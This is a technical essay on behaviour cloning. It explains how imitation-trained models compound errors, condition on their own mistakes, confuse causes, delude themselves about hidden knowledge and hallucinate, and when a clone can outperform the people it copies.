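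Length alone was much less of a problem for larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as more errors were planted in the history, and across the models tested this effect grew with model size.

A good clone should be expected to make more errors after it has made one. A pretrained model predicts text by inferring what sort of author is writing, and a page of wrong sums is evidence of a careless author. Suppose that 95% of authors make an error on 1% of their sums and the other 5% make one on 30%. The chance of an error on the first sum is about 2.5%. After one wrong sum, the probability that the author is careless rises from 5% to 61%, and the chance of an error on the next sum rises to 19%. A more accurate model of people follows this evidence more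 closely. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model is drifting towards a personality that makes mistakes.

So LeCun's assumption that errors are independent can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. In this task, one error made the next more likely, which is compounding error in its original sense.

### Reasoning before answering

The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. These models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

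Prompting ordinary models to show their working was not enough to stop planted errors from reducing accuracy. The researchers first suspected that the planted answers no longer matched the working beside them, so they generated new working that matched the answers, but the effect remained.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why the reasoning models differ. The first is that developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a text the way it began. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models work on each new turn without referring back to their previous answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one family of reasoning models.

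A test with ordinary models gives some support to the second. When the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns, the models lasted longer because fewer old mistakes remained in the context. This works for a running sum, which needs only the last total, but not for a task that depends on much earlier turns.

Asking models to check their own work had mixed results. Gemma3 models that recalculated the whole sum at each turn did better at first, but then filled their context windows and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

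Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single response. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 managed no more than six words. Among reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini's about one in 540.

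A running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also looked through descriptions of failed runs by agents in three more realistic settings. They estimated that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failures on questions that require research, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. They identified these cases from accounts of repeated mistakes, and admit that whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of opinion. An agent may also repeat an action because it fails to generate a better one, which would look the same as self-conditioning.

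### How long a task can be

If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the task, a model that had to write 100,000 tokens would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁷. Yet agents now complete tasks of that length. METR measures task length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how many tokens the model writes or how long it runs.

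By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 paper.

These results refute the prediction that long answers must fail, but the algebra still holds. To have even odds of success over 100,000 tokens, a model must have about a seven in a million chance per token of making a fatal error that it doesn't correct. Models have reached that level by making fewer serious mistakes, correcting more of them, or both, but the horizon alone isn't enough to tell which.

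If the risk of failure per hour of work were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks, and these fell less with task length than constant risk would predict. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but they completed 13%.

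An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, departs from the constant error rate in the same direction. Under LeCun's formula, the horizon at 50% success should be 3.1 times the horizon at 80%. METR measured 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The ratio is almost 11, although the estimates are noisy because the test has so few long tasks.

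Recovery would produce this pattern, but so would differences between tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds at half of the tasks of each length and always fails at the rest. Its success rate would be 50% at every length, even if it never corrected a mistake. OpenAI's figures suggest large differences of this sort, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

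A rate of 50% is also a low bar for work that has to be reliable, as Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He adds that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, not from the models alone. If so, the tools are one reason the no-recovery assumption fails, because a crash shows the agent that something is wrong, whereas a wrong total in a running sum gives no such sign.

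Ordinary work is harder than the benchmark in other ways. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark trends would suggest tasks 33 to 41 times as long. The METR result is therefore good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a day's work when success is easy to check, but weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

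Training beyond cloning probably accounts for part of the progress. Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives a model no practice at recovering from errors, because every demonstration treats the preceding steps as correct. Some demonstrations do include a mistake and its correction, but the mistake is somebody else's. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so it trains on the situations its own errors lead to. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015. No experiment described here separates its effect on long tasks from the effects of larger models, better tools or longer reasoning.

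### On-policy distillation

Another way to train a model on its own text stays closer to cloning. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. In the ordinary version the student trains on fixed texts, so it still never meets its own mistakes. On-policy distillation uses the student's own writing:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
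2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. At every position, it gives a probability to each possible next token.
3. A computer compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer together.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

One possible loss at each position is

Σ q log(q/p),

where q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the student has just made a slip in a calculation. It gives a probability of 0.8 to "so", which would carry on from the wrong number, and 0.2 to "wait", which would begin a correction. The teacher has noticed the slip and gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53 nats, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student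 thus learns what to do after an error of its own, which no finished text could have shown it.

Distillation on the student's own answers is DAgger with a model as the expert. The student's unfinished answer is the state the policy has reached, and the teacher's next-token probabilities are the expert's label for that state. In DAgger, the expert labels each state with a single action, whereas the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each label carries more information. DAgger also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, while a distillation program can discard old answers and have the student write new ones.

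Using a teacher model as the expert mostly removes the main obstacle to DAgger, which is the expert's time. A person would find it tedious to say what should follow each of a thousand half-finished sentences, but a teacher model can do it in one pass. This is possible because the student's whole answer already exists, and generating that answer is the slow part.

Dhakal and colleagues compared several methods on a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. They trained on 15,000 instructions with answers and tested on five sets of instructions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with a reference answer. The teacher scored 23.52.

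| Method | Text used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed | 16.56 |
| Ordinary distillation | Fixed | 17.20 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
| DistiLLM | Student's own | 17.88 |
| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.12 |
| DistillLens with MiniLLM | Both | 21.86 |

All three on-policy methods beat plain fine-tuning by 1 to 4.8 points, but part of that gain comes from the teacher's richer labels, which fine-tuning lacks. Compared with ordinary distillation, which also uses a teacher, GKD gained only 0.3 points and MiniLLM gained 4.1. The methods also differ in their losses and other details, so training on the student's own text does not explain all of MiniLLM's gain.

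DistillLens came within 0.2 points of MiniLLM on fixed text, and trained faster. It trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output. A student that copies its teacher more closely makes fewer mistakes, which may reduce the need to train it to recover from them. These models are tiny by current standards, and overlap with a reference answer is a poor test of whether a model corrects its own errors.

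The method also depends on the teacher judging flawed text well. In the running-sum experiment, large models that answered without reasoning became less accurate when the history contained errors. Given a student's faulty answer, such a teacher might assign a high probability to another mistake, because it is itself a clone and may predict what usually follows text that has already gone wrong. The student would then learn to copy the mistake. DAgger's human expert, by contrast, can see that a car on the verge should be on the road.

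## When the model copies an action without its reason

A recording shows what a driver saw and did, but not which part of the scene made her act. A network trained on it may rely on something that merely accompanied the action. The network may also have to imitate choices that depended on knowledge missing from the recording.

### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives that image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on.

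Training does not expose the mistake, because the copied rule is nearly always right on the recorded data. In an invented example of 1,000 frames, a driver stops five times and brakes for 20 frames each time. The rule "brake if the brake light was on in the previous frame" is wrong once at the start of each stop and once at the end, so it is right in 990 of the 1,000 frames. On the road, however, a network following this rule never stops the car, because it brakes only if the light is already on, and the light stays off until it brakes.

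This is causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal it, because a person drove in those too, so the light still matched the braking. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low loss on recorded data but poor performance when the policy acts.

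### Repeating the previous action

The demonstrator's last action is often the easiest cue for a model to use. If a player holds a key for one second and a computer records 20 frames a second, repeating the last action is correct for 19 of the 20 frames. At five frames a second it is correct for only four of the five, so copying is more accurate at higher recording rates. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this reliance on the last action the copycat problem.

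De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game *Pong*. They trained two sets of policies and gave only one set the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In *Pong*, they scored fewer points despite having a lower held-out loss.

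The paper also reprints results for driving policies that other researchers trained in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving, the policy with the history needed an average of 2.94 interventions, against 1.30 for the other. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though this difference is less certain because the counts varied so much.

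Switching the light on and off at random would show whether it causes the braking, and the driver would ignore it. De Haan and colleagues based a remedy on this idea. They split the observation into separate parts and trained one network to act with any subset of them hidden. Ten parts give 1,024 subsets. They then looked for the best subset, either by asking an expert about situations where versions of the network disagreed or by letting the versions act and comparing their scores. The first method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. The second needs a reward, which cloning was supposed to avoid.

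Other remedies use more specific knowledge. Wen and colleagues assume that the previous action is the misleading cue, so their method can work from recordings alone. Pfrommer and colleagues change the starting conditions of demonstrations. For the car, this could mean beginning some drives with the light already on. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

### History in OCBench

In OCBench, Park and Levine ruled out a shortage of data as the explanation for these failures by training policies on a constant supply of new demonstrations. A shortage could have caused them because a small collection contains few moments when the light does not match the braking. Some policies received the previous 24 observations, about half a second of history, as well as the current one.

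The policies with history had lower loss and action error, but could still do worse at the task. Park and Levine offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The policy may have learned to repeat the last action, which it can infer from how the arm has just moved. Or a longer input may give a situation more ways to differ from the training data, which would be ordinary distribution shift.

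### Pixels2Play

Yue and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with their game-playing model, Pixels2Play. Its 8,300 hours of recordings cover more than 40 games at 20 frames a second. The network receives the current screen, shrunk to 192 by 192 pixels, along with earlier screens and the actions taken at each.

The team knew that a model given its past actions tends to copy them, but they kept this input because models without it played less like people. A model that received its past actions learned to hold a key for several frames before switching, as players do. Copying was strong when the team had little data and when the main network predicted the keys and mouse movements directly. It became much weaker when they enlarged the dataset and had the main network produce a single summary, which a small second network turned into keys and mouse movements.

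To study the effect of depth, the researchers first built a toy version of the brake-light problem. The input had one value for an obstacle, one for the brake light from the previous step and three of random noise. The demonstrator always braked for an obstacle and never otherwise. Since obstacles stayed for several steps, the light usually matched the braking. The measure of success was

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

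A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second has c = 2.2. If the network follows the light instead, and these probabilities are reversed, c = −2.2.

Every network with at least one non-linear layer eventually learned to follow the obstacle, and deeper networks learned faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although it could represent a rule that solved the problem, so the failure came from how training searched for a rule.

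No such formula exists for a real game, so the researchers measured how much the full models relied on the screen:

1. They took a recorded sequence and divided it into equal stretches.
2. They replaced randomly chosen images with images from other scenes in the same game, and left the recorded actions alone.
3. At the end of each stretch, they compared the model's probabilities before and after the replacement, using the sum Σ p log(p/p′), where p is a probability with the original images and p′ with the altered ones.

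A model that just repeats its last action scores zero, because the actions have not changed. If the replacement lowers the probability of a key press from 0.9 to 0.6, that comparison contributes 0.23.

The team trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. They scored each model at the point in training where its test loss was lowest. Larger models and models trained on more data generally relied more on the screen, but this pattern did not hold for the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

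The "causality score" detects only copying from the action history, so a model that braked because of a light visible on the screen would still score well. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so a high score does not guarantee that a model will handle new situations. The large models do not isolate the effect of depth, since the 600-million-parameter network had nine layers and the 300-million-parameter one had twenty. The evidence for depth itself comes mainly from the toy problem.

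The largest model played best. In blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred it to the smaller models, and in a simple shooting game it scored 37, while the others scored between 21 and 28. But the models did not always learn why an action mattered. In a maze in *Quake*, the player must press three red buttons to open a door, and without instructions the models consistently failed to press all three. The researchers attribute this to training, which hardly penalises skipping a button because doing so changes the recorded behaviour very little. Adding the instruction "press the red button" substantially raised the success rate, though each model had only five attempts.

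### How far the two results conflict

Park and Levine compared policies with and without history and measured success at a task. Yue and colleagues gave history to every model they scored and measured how much each relied on images. The measurements are compatible, because a model could rely more on images as it grew and still act worse than one with no history.

The disagreement is over how to fix causal confusion. Yue and colleagues suggest that simply using more data and larger models may be a practical solution. The OCBench policies had as much data as they could use, yet adding history to their input could still make them perform worse. This is evidence against relying on data alone if the policies were copying their last action, but we can conclude little about causal confusion if the longer input caused ordinary distribution shift.

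The demonstrations may also explain the difference. In the toy problem, the obstacle predicts braking perfectly and the light does not, so a policy that relies on the obstacle has a lower log loss once training has found it. OCBench's demonstrator follows a random plan that the current observation does not reveal. Past movements contain real information about that plan, so more data should not teach the network to ignore them. History is not always harmful, since 16 or 20 recent observations helped robots in the earlier experiments by Zeng and colleagues. Nobody has yet compared policies with and without history across a range of model sizes on tasks like these.

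### The prize and the frog

In the toy problem, the recording includes both the obstacle and the light, so the data can show which one matters. When the reason is missing from every recording, more recordings of the same kind cannot help in the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the consequence with a game.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A clone trained on them correctly learns that experts open each box half the time and always find the prize.

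Now the clone plays. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. To predict what is inside, it applies ordinary conditioning, which treats the choice as if the expert had made it:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and box 2, respectively. Whichever box the clone picks, it therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half. The clone has treated its own guess as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

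The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action imposed from outside the process that produced the recordings. The clone opens box 1 with some probability q, and q is the same wherever the prize is. So

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × q)/(½ × q + ½ × q) = ½,

where "do" marks the intervention. The q cancels, so the choice reveals nothing about the prize. Only what the clone finds in the box does.

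Conditioning on the choice of box was correct for the recordings, where an opened box always contained the prize. The clone has minimised its log loss perfectly, and the error appears only when its own choices replace the expert's. Similarly, a driver might turn left after hearing on the radio that the bridge is open. A clone that has no radio and turns left at random would treat its own turn as a sign that the bridge is open, and might approach it at full speed.

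### Learning nothing from failure

Feedback does not always correct such an error. Ortega and colleagues modelled a gambling game with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the clone pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so if the clone conditions on its own pull as if the expert had made it, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best by six. The loss divides those odds by three, because the best lever fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. Together, the two factors double the odds despite the loss. If the clone treats its pull as an intervention, the factor of six disappears and the odds fall to a third of their earlier value, as they should.

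In three sample runs of 20 pulls with conditioning, the clone settled on a wrong lever twice. In three runs with interventions, it tried more levers early and chose the best one in 14 of the 15 final pulls. Six short runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the same pattern follows from the arithmetic.

### When the problem vanishes

Self-delusion disappears if the clone can observe whatever the expert knew. If a label on the box shows where the prize is, the clone's choice adds no evidence about the prize's location, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same answer. Self-delusion also disappears when the expert's choices do not depend on hidden knowledge. Even when something is hidden, the effect can be negligible if the observations reveal most of it. For example, a detailed enough camera image often shows what task the demonstrator was doing.

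An expert's corrections can remove the problem, but more data and a larger network do not while the relevant knowledge stays hidden. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the clone acts during training, its action stays in the history, and the expert, who knows the answer, says what the clone should have done. Since the clone's past actions were guesses, the network learns that they carry no information about the prize. DAgger collects similar corrections, but its advantage shrinks as the clone's predictions become exact. When the relevant knowledge is hidden, the corrections remain necessary even if the predictions are exact.

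If the clone opens a different box from the one the expert opened, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Even if another recording begins with the clone's choice, it may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues described learning to avoid self-delusion purely from recordings as an open problem.

This problem can arise in language models because their words and the user's words enter the same text. The model's own tokens then count as evidence about the author, which is consistent with the running-sum experiment, where the model conditioned on its own errors. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but it soon returns to cheeseburgers because its earlier sentence is still in the conversation and looks like evidence. They add that if a model's output enters the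 next model's training data, training on it will confirm the same errors.

### Knowledge the author had

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. Cloning can produce one even when everything the model has written so far is true. Suppose the training data includes thousands of short biographies whose writers looked up each date of birth and so wrote "born on 7 March", without "perhaps". When the model starts a biography of somebody whose birthday it has no information about, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. If the date is a single token, the loss is log 365, or 5.9 nats. Putting more probability on "perhaps" would raise the loss, because biographers seldom write it. The model therefore samples a date and states it as confidently as the biographers did, without having looked it up.

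Leo Gao gives the general form of the argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. As with unnamed authors, the clone averages its predictions over what the demonstrator might have known. Choosing an action from that average is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. The clone also asks questions only as often as the demonstrator did, although it may have less information and need to ask more. Gao stresses that nothing in the output shows that the action rests on a guess. Conversely, a clone that is better than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as often as the demonstrator did.

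### Schulman's argument

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied this reasoning to supervised fine-tuning in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley (published by Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reports that one of his examples was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the network already has this fact from pretraining, fine-tuning on the example teaches it to answer with facts it has. If it doesn't, the same example teaches it to produce a film title without having the fact. Conversely, a demonstration that withholds an answer the network has teaches it to withhold facts it could give.

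The people who write the demonstrations cannot easily avoid either error, because they do not know which facts the network contains. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on a larger one's answers. The small model would learn to answer as confidently as the larger one without containing the same facts, and would hallucinate more.

Schulman proposed using cloning to teach a model phrases for admitting doubt, questioning a false premise or correcting a mistake. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to use them, by rewarding answers according to whether they are right. This depends on the network having some internal indication of whether it can answer correctly, and Schulman argued that language models do have one, at least for simple questions.

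Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and readers raised two objections below the post. One was that Goldberg seems to assume fine-tuning changes only how the network uses its knowledge. Developers often adjust all the weights, so training on "Solo" could also teach the network the fact. But this would add only the facts in the demonstrations, and the network may still learn to answer other questions without knowing the answers.

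The other objection was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models trained only by supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and the models that had also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the published chart averaged over model sizes, and that fine-tuning alone beat the reinforcement learning variant on this measure only for the largest model. Either way, the results do not show the simple ranking that Schulman's argument suggests. A later experiment by Zorik Gekhman and others partially supports his argument, because it found that fine-tuning on new facts could reduce hallucinations at first but that they increased later.

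### Why pretraining alone produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. They asked a 600-billion-parameter model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to give the date only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Turn the language model into a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

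error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test statements and δ is zero, at least 19.5% of what it writes is false.

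The quantity δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and the frequency of those statements in the data. The log loss tends to keep δ small, just as it favoured matching the drivers' proportions at the junction, because if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the training text very badly.

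This only appears to contradict Leo Gao's title, because the two papers use calibration in different senses. The biography model is well calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Its text is still overconfident, because it states the sampled date without indicating that uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error on facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday examples concern a person mentioned only once, then about 20% of further examples would concern people the training data never mentions, and the model can only guess their birthdays. The formal bound subtracts some corrections, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples and perfect calibration.

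But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no such statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, which they say include references to books and articles. A weak model can explain some of these errors. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten separate trials. The word reaches the network as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

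Some systems can also avoid hallucination entirely. A database of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The theorem covers models that match the distribution of their training text, and further training can reduce a model's errors while making it match that distribution less closely.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

Whether further training teaches a model to admit ignorance depends on the reward. Leo Gao expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration, since overconfidence would lower the reward. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the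 tenth gave only partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including a confidence threshold, t, with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

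| Chance the answer is right | Usual grading | Penalty of nine points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −8.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The question has to state the confidence threshold. Otherwise a model has no indication of how cautious to be, and developers cannot agree on which behaviour is best. The argument that existing tests keep models hallucinating is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not check it by training models under both scoring rules. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

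Developers use reinforcement learning from human or AI judgements after cloning, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of common misconceptions. It can also damage calibration. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning. Search helps by giving the model the source an author would have consulted, as in WebGPT, but when the search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

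Long answers are harder to grade than a simple fact such as a birthday. A hundred lines of code may contain one mistake, and a passage can mislead without stating anything false. Schulman pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but did not measure how much more accurate one was. The people comparing the answers often lacked the information to check a claim, so they preferred what sounded right.

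## Whether a clone can do better than the people it copies

At the lowest possible log loss, a clone takes each action as often as the people it copies, so one might expect it to do exactly as well as they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose that each of k demonstrators is equally likely to have supplied the recorded action in any situation, and write fᵢ(a | o) for the probability that demonstrator i takes action a. The clone with the lowest loss is their average,

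f(a | o) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(a | o).

If every action earns a score, a clone that samples its actions from the average of the demonstrators' action probabilities has an expected score equal to the average of theirs. Its expected score therefore cannot exceed the best demonstrator's.

The proof assumes that the clone samples in the proportions it learned, and that the demonstrators are equally represented in every situation. A clone can outperform its demonstrators when either assumption fails.

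### Removing noise

Suppose that 60% of people answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly over four wrong answers. A perfect clone gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.1. It is right 60% of the time if it samples from these probabilities, but always right if it gives its most probable answer, because no wrong answer is as common as the right one.

Developers usually control this with a setting called the temperature, τ. Software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so τ = 1 changes nothing. At τ = 0.5, squaring turns the right answer's 0.6 into 0.36 and each of the four wrong answers' 0.1 into 0.01, so after rescaling the right answer is 90% likely. At τ = 0.25, it is 99.7% likely.

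A clone can find the right answer even when most of the people it copies don't know it. If five specialists each know a different fifth of a subject and guess at random among ten possible answers on everything else, each gets 28% of the questions right. Averaged over the five, the right answer to any question has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong answer 0.08, so a clone that learns this average and always picks the most probable answer gets every question right.

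Lowering the temperature doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of them give one particular wrong answer, a clone that was wrong 60% of the time will be wrong every time once the temperature is lowered to zero. At the junction, most drivers take the road to the washed-out bridge, so the clone would always take it.

### The chess study

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested noise removal on chess. They used about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model was a transformer with 50 million parameters that predicted the text of a game one character at a time. It received the moves and the result, but no board, rules or ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

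At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any of the players they had copied. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players.

Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often sound. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

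The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They checked this by measuring how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variation in the datasets that included stronger players. These positions occur mainly in the opening and endgame, so the check leaves out most of the middlegame. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing noise is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

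### Combining what different people know

People often share mistakes about subjects they don't know well, but they also tend to write less about those subjects. A lawyer who is always right about law and always wrong about cooking would score 50% on a test covering both equally, as would a cook with the opposite strengths. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the cook 90% of the text about cooking, a clone that simply samples would score 90%. It beats both without any change in temperature because the demonstrators are no longer equally represented in every situation.

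Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this kind of selection with an invented body of facts. They trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, who each held some true and some false beliefs. When the experts' errors were independent, training on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts produced a model that was over 80% accurate. In another experiment, each expert specialised in certain areas and knew 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided they wrote mainly about what they knew.

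Some questions have answers that no single person knows. If one author knows only who designed a bridge, and another knows only where that person was born, neither can say where the bridge's designer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which some expert knew in full. The model then answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, which splits the question into two steps that different experts could answer.

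The experiments used fixed sentence patterns and fictional facts, so we can infer little from their percentages about language models trained on the web. But the experiments show that ordinary training on human text can produce a model with wider knowledge than any of the people who wrote that text.

### Asking for good behaviour

Developers can also label recordings by quality and then ask the clone for the best kind. The label becomes part of the input, and training still uses the log loss. By Bayes' rule, the clone learns

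π(a | o, good) = π(a | o) × P(good | o, a)/P(good | o),

where P(good | o, a) is the probability that a recording has the label "good" after action a. At the junction, an engineer could label each drive by whether it reached the town. None of the seventy drivers who turned left would have the label and all thirty who turned right would. Given the label "good", the clone turns right every time, although most of the drivers turned left.

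This does not always select the best action, because a bad choice sometimes turns out well. Suppose half the drivers refuel and always arrive, while the other half skip refuelling and arrive half the time. Drivers who skipped refuelling made a third of the successful drives, so a clone asked for a successful drive skips it one time in three. The clone arrives on 83% of its journeys, better than the drivers' 75% but worse than always refuelling. The formula also gives no probability to an action that no demonstrator took.

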